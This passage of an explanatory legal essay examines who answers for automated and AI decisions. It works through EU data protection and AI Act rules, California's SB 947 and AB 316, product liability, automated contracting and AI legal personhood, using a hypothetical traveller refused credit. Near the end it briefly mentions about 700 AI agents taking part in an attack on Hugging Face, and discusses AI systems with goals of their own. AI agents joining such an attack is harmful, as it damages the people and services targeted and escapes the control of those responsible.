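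A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. In practice, Article 22 often gives people a hearing after an automated refusal rather than requiring a human to decide beforehand.

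The company could also evade the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on each refusal. The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in *SCHUFA*, decided on 7 December 2023. A German applicant who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA, a credit agency, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise the agency would owe the applicant nothing because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

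Under this ruling, the traveller has a claim against the scoring firm even if an employee signs the travel company's refusals. The Court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. A lender that departed from the scores in a third of cases would be harder to classify. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system treat it as if it operated autonomously, but this is practical advice, and the document disclaims any legal interpretation.

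The EU may soon loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would have replaced the right with a list of situations in which companies may automate decisions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, apparently dropped this restructuring from its first draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The preamble to a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) addresses a narrower issue, stating that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even when a person could also have made the decision. A strict reading of "necessary" would rarely let the travel company automate its assessment of instalment plans, because it could always hire someone to do it.

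The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). As of late November, negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its own position (The Legal 500, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

A newer, broader rule applies to loans. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose national versions should apply from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender for an explanation, give her own view and have the decision reviewed. The traveller could use this right without arguing over whether the decision was "solely" automated.

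The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A company may now make most significant decisions automatically if it informs the person and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British traveller would have much the same rights after a refusal as one in the EU, but the company would no longer need one of the three exceptions before automating the decision. But the British text is stricter about rubber-stamping, because a decision counts as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it.

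### Human oversight in the AI Act and in California

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the general law on AI that the EU adopted in 2024, is mainly about design. It requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

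High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so these duties would cover the scoring firm's software, but they do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the agreement of May 2026 that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the EU adopted the AI part of its omnibus on 29 June. The delay also affects a simpler duty in Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, notes that the agreement set fixed dates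 for this duty too.

California's Senate Bill 947 governs the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss employees. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the output, and must discard it if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee receives a written notice with the name or details of someone to contact, and can ask for a description of the employee's data that the system used.

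The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that version would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The new law therefore does not protect applicants whom software rejects.

The statute lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse's software gives a worker a low productivity score because a faulty scanner missed half her parcels, the scanner's records will support the score. The statute also lets the reviewer use personnel files or interview witnesses, which could reveal the fault, but it leaves the choice to the employer. The reviewer might also defer to the software, as reviewers often do.

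Much will depend on the word "primarily". National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the statute doesn't define it and predicts litigation over its meaning. Employers have a reason to claim that the software was just one of several factors, because they then don't have to corroborate its output or notify the worker. The legislature partly anticipated this. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system for a dismissal, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. But a worwho never receives a notice may not know that the employer used a system at all.

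The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty, in addition to other remedies. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) also reproduces earlier drafts, which would have expressly allowed workers to sue.

### Making someone pay, whoever decided

Rules on human review regulate how an organisation reaches a decision. Liability rules do not have to, because they can make a company pay for harm whether an employee, an AI system or both made the decision.

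The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A commentary on Mondaq calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and links the law to the IBM line that computers can never be held accountable.

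AB 316 is narrow. It creates no new right to compensation, so an injured person still has to prove negligence or some other ground for a claim. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* shows that defendants also keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company can no longer argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This remaining defence is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. AB 316 therefore doesn't settle whether an unpredictable system leaves its victims without compensation, and courts will have to decide how much a company that deploys such a system should foresee.

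The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, does more for some victims because they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. They must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must adopt national rules by 9 December 2026, and those rules will cover products that reach the market after that date.

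A manufacturer may be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controls the product, for example through updates. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. The directive also makes claims about technically complex products easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If proof would still be excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. But manufacturers can generally escape liability by proving that the best scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

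None of this helps the traveller recover her €300. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes. It does not cover financial loss alone. If the travel company's app had wiped the photographs from her phone, she might have had a claim against the app's manufacturer, but she has no such claim for being wrongly refused credit. Discrimination falls outside the directive for the same reason.

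The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to help with claims that depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission said in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims whose harm the Product Liability Directive does not cover therefore depend on other laws, mostly national ones that differ from country to country.

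The best of these for the traveller is the GDPR. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, including distress. They claim against a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. If two controllers are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to the victim for the full amount, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. This works like the liability firebreak that Tomašev and colleagues propose, but it is set by law instead of by agreement.

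The scoring firm broke its duty to keep accurate data when it mixed up two people's records. The travel company would also be liable if it had no valid exception for automating the refusal and the traveller could show that this cost her the fare. Her case would be much weaker if the scoring firm had the right data about her but wrongly predicted that she would not pay. A prediction can be mistaken without any breach, in which case she could not get compensation under Article 82, though she could still demand a review.

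### Contracts that no person has read

The traveller's €460 flight raises the opposite question, whether an AI system can commit someone to a purchase. The law of agency, which deals with people who act for others, seems the natural place to look. If the traveller had sent a human assistant who ignored her request to keep the cost down, she might still have to pay, provided her own conduct had led the company to believe he could accept the price. This is called apparent authority. She could then claim the money from him for exceeding his instructions.

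An AI agent doesn't fit this arrangement, because it cannot owe her anything. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, her booking a flight through the assistant is legally similar to filling in the form herself. She has a claim against the assistant's provider only if the provider broke a promise or duty of its own.

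In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, provides that two parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Under the act, a person who types ten seats when she wants one can usually cancel if she acts promptly and the seller's system gave her no chance to correct the mistake. This protection does not extend to someone whose own machine made the mistake.

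Courts have also had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade without human involvement. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they resulted from an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer of the software that profited had known when he wrote it. He had not known that anyone would trade by mistake at such prices, so most of the judges upheld the contracts. The programs were deterministic: they always gave the same output for the same input. It is less clear whose knowledge counts when an agent is built on a language model, because its maker did not write the rule it followed.

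The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. It attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system. It also includes an optional exception for actions that the person could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this. The €460 price would probably bind the traveller, because nothing about it would alert the travel company that she had not expected it. If her assistant had accepted €46,000 for an economy seat, the company could hardly claim that it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

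### Requiring records and explanations

The traveller cannot contest a mix-up that she doesn't know about. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency would not explain the assessment in full, claiming that the details were trade secrets.

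The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a description of every computational step would not be enough. The judges suggested that an agency might instead tell the customer how much the result would have changed if the data had been different.

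This approach would help the traveller if the scoring firm told her what actually lowered her score. If it said that her score would have been 710 instead of 540 without the two unpaid debts, she would immediately see that the debts are not hers. If it said only that a higher income would have raised her score above 600, that could be true but would not reveal the mistake. Neither explanation would tell her why 600 is a reasonable threshold, which is Ji's complaint about research on recourse.

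The judges also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the company's. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. Customers may therefore have to go through a regulator, which takes time, but the company cannot decide alone whether to withhold the information.

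The right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, so *SCHUFA* affects it too. Without that ruling, the scoring firm could have refused to explain on the grounds that the travel company made the decision.

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system has the right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated. It will probably have little practical use before December 2027 because it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

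Legal duties to explain decisions are older than AI. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons, whether a clerk or a formula made the decision. Because the duty applies either way, nobody has to settle how automated the decision was.

### What each company owes the traveller

| Rule | Position in late 2026 | What it gives the traveller |
|---|---|---|
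| GDPR, Article 22 | In force, with changes under negotiation | A human reconsideration by the travel company, and probably by the scoring firm under *SCHUFA* |
| Consumer Credit Directive | National rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 | An explanation and a review by whoever would have lent the money, here the travel company |
| UK reform | In force | The same kind of hearing, if British law governed her case |
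| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Later, software that people can oversee from the scoring firm, and capable overseers at the travel company |
| California's SB 947 | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 | Nothing, because she is not an employee |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Nothing in the EU. In a Californian lawsuit, neither company could blame the AI |
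| Product Liability Directive | National rules due by 9 December 2026 | Nothing, because she lost only money |
| GDPR, Article 82 | In force | €300 from the scoring firm, and possibly from the travel company, if their breaches caused the loss |
| GDPR, Article 15 | In force | An explanation of the score from the scoring firm, and of the refusal from the travel company |

The law entitles her to find out about the namesake, have a person reconsider the refusal and claim her €300. But she has to start each step herself, against two companies, for a sum that would pay for only a few hours of a lawyer's time. She may give up, and the scoring firm may keep mistaking other people for one another. Data protection authorities can act without a lawsuit, and for serious breaches they can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. How much the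 threat of a fine deters the firm depends on whether anyone reports the mistake.

### Deployers or developers?

The laws differ on which company should be held responsible first. The Product Liability Directive mainly targets whoever made the product. SB 947 puts all the duties on the employer that uses the software. AB 316 covers both developers and users, and lets each argue that the other was at fault.

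In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt, a lawyer, and deVadoss, an AI researcher, argue for concentrating accountability on deployers. They say that harm from an agent usually comes from how an organisation combines a model with its own data, tools and instructions, and from how much authority it gives the resulting system, rather than from one defective part. They write that an organisation's choice to let an agent act without human review should carry legal duties. They also want the parties to divide responsibility explicitly in advance, so that courts do not have to reconstruct it afterwards.

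This fits the travel company, which set the threshold at 600 and decided that no employee would look at refusals. The scoring firm may not even know what its customers do with a low score. If only developers were liable, deployers would also have less reason to test a system before using it for something new.

But a deployer often cannot find or repair a fault in software it did not make. Suppose the scoring firm serves 200 companies, and its mix-ups wrongly cost five customers of each company €300 a year. The total harm is

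200 × 5 × €300 = €300,000 a year,

but each company's share is only €1,500. If checking the scores would cost a company €5,000 a year, it would be cheaper to compensate the five customers. The scoring firm could fix its matching software for €40,000. If the firm is liable for the whole €300,000, it has every reason to do so. If only the companies are liable, none of them would pay for the repair alone, although together they would save a great deal by it.

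In theory, the 200 companies could solve this problem with contracts that require the firm to repair its software or reimburse them. But small customers seldom have the bargaining power to get such terms, and the firm's standard terms may limit what it will pay. The Product Liability Directive forbids contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability towards the injured person, but it leaves businesses some freedom to divide the cost between themselves.

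In American discrimination law, one court has moved towards holding the developer accountable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California let his claim proceed on the theory that Workday was legally the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates. The judge said that treating software differently from human decision-makers could gut anti-discrimination law. She did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

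Workday differs from a company that sells spreadsheets because its software allegedly helped choose between applicants. That seems a sensible distinction. A developer whose product supplies a judgement should answer for the quality of that judgement, and a deployer should answer for where it uses the product and what it lets the product do. When a victim cannot tell which of them failed, it is fairer to let her claim the full amount from either, as Article 82 does, than to make her investigate the relations between the two companies.

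### Legal personhood for AI systems

A more radical answer would be to make the AI system itself liable. A legal person is anything that can own property, owe duties, sue and be sued, such as a company. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause.

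More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission on liability concluded that personhood was unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could and should answer for the harm. The Parliament changed course in October 2020, stating in a resolution that AI systems have no legal personality. Some American states have gone further. Utah, for example, passed a law in 2024 that forbids its courts and agencies to recognise an AI system as a legal person.

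The main objection to making software a legal person is that its victims might go uncompensated. If the scoring firm's software were a legal person with only €100 in assets, the traveller could win her case and still not recover her €300, while the firm that profited from the software might owe her nothing. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people could use artificial persons in this way to shield themselves from liability. A legislator could require owners to give each system enough capital or insurance, but requiring owners to insure their own liability would protect victims just as well without creating a new kind of legal person.

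A court would also find it hard to decide what the person is. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The court could count them as 700 persons, as one model running in 700 copies, or as a group whose members changed by the hour. Companies avoid this difficulty because they have a registered name, an address and directors who receive the court's letters.

A few scholars still see a case for giving AI systems legal rights. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), argue that future systems with goals of their own might behave better if they could own property, make contracts and sue, because they would stand to lose from conflict with people and gain from cooperation. This would give them the stake that present agents lack as actors in Bovens's sense. But the argument assumes that a system would value its property and respond to the threat of losing it,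 which nobody has established for the agents that companies deploy today. Granting these rights would also put money and legal power in the hands of systems whose goals people do not fully understand.
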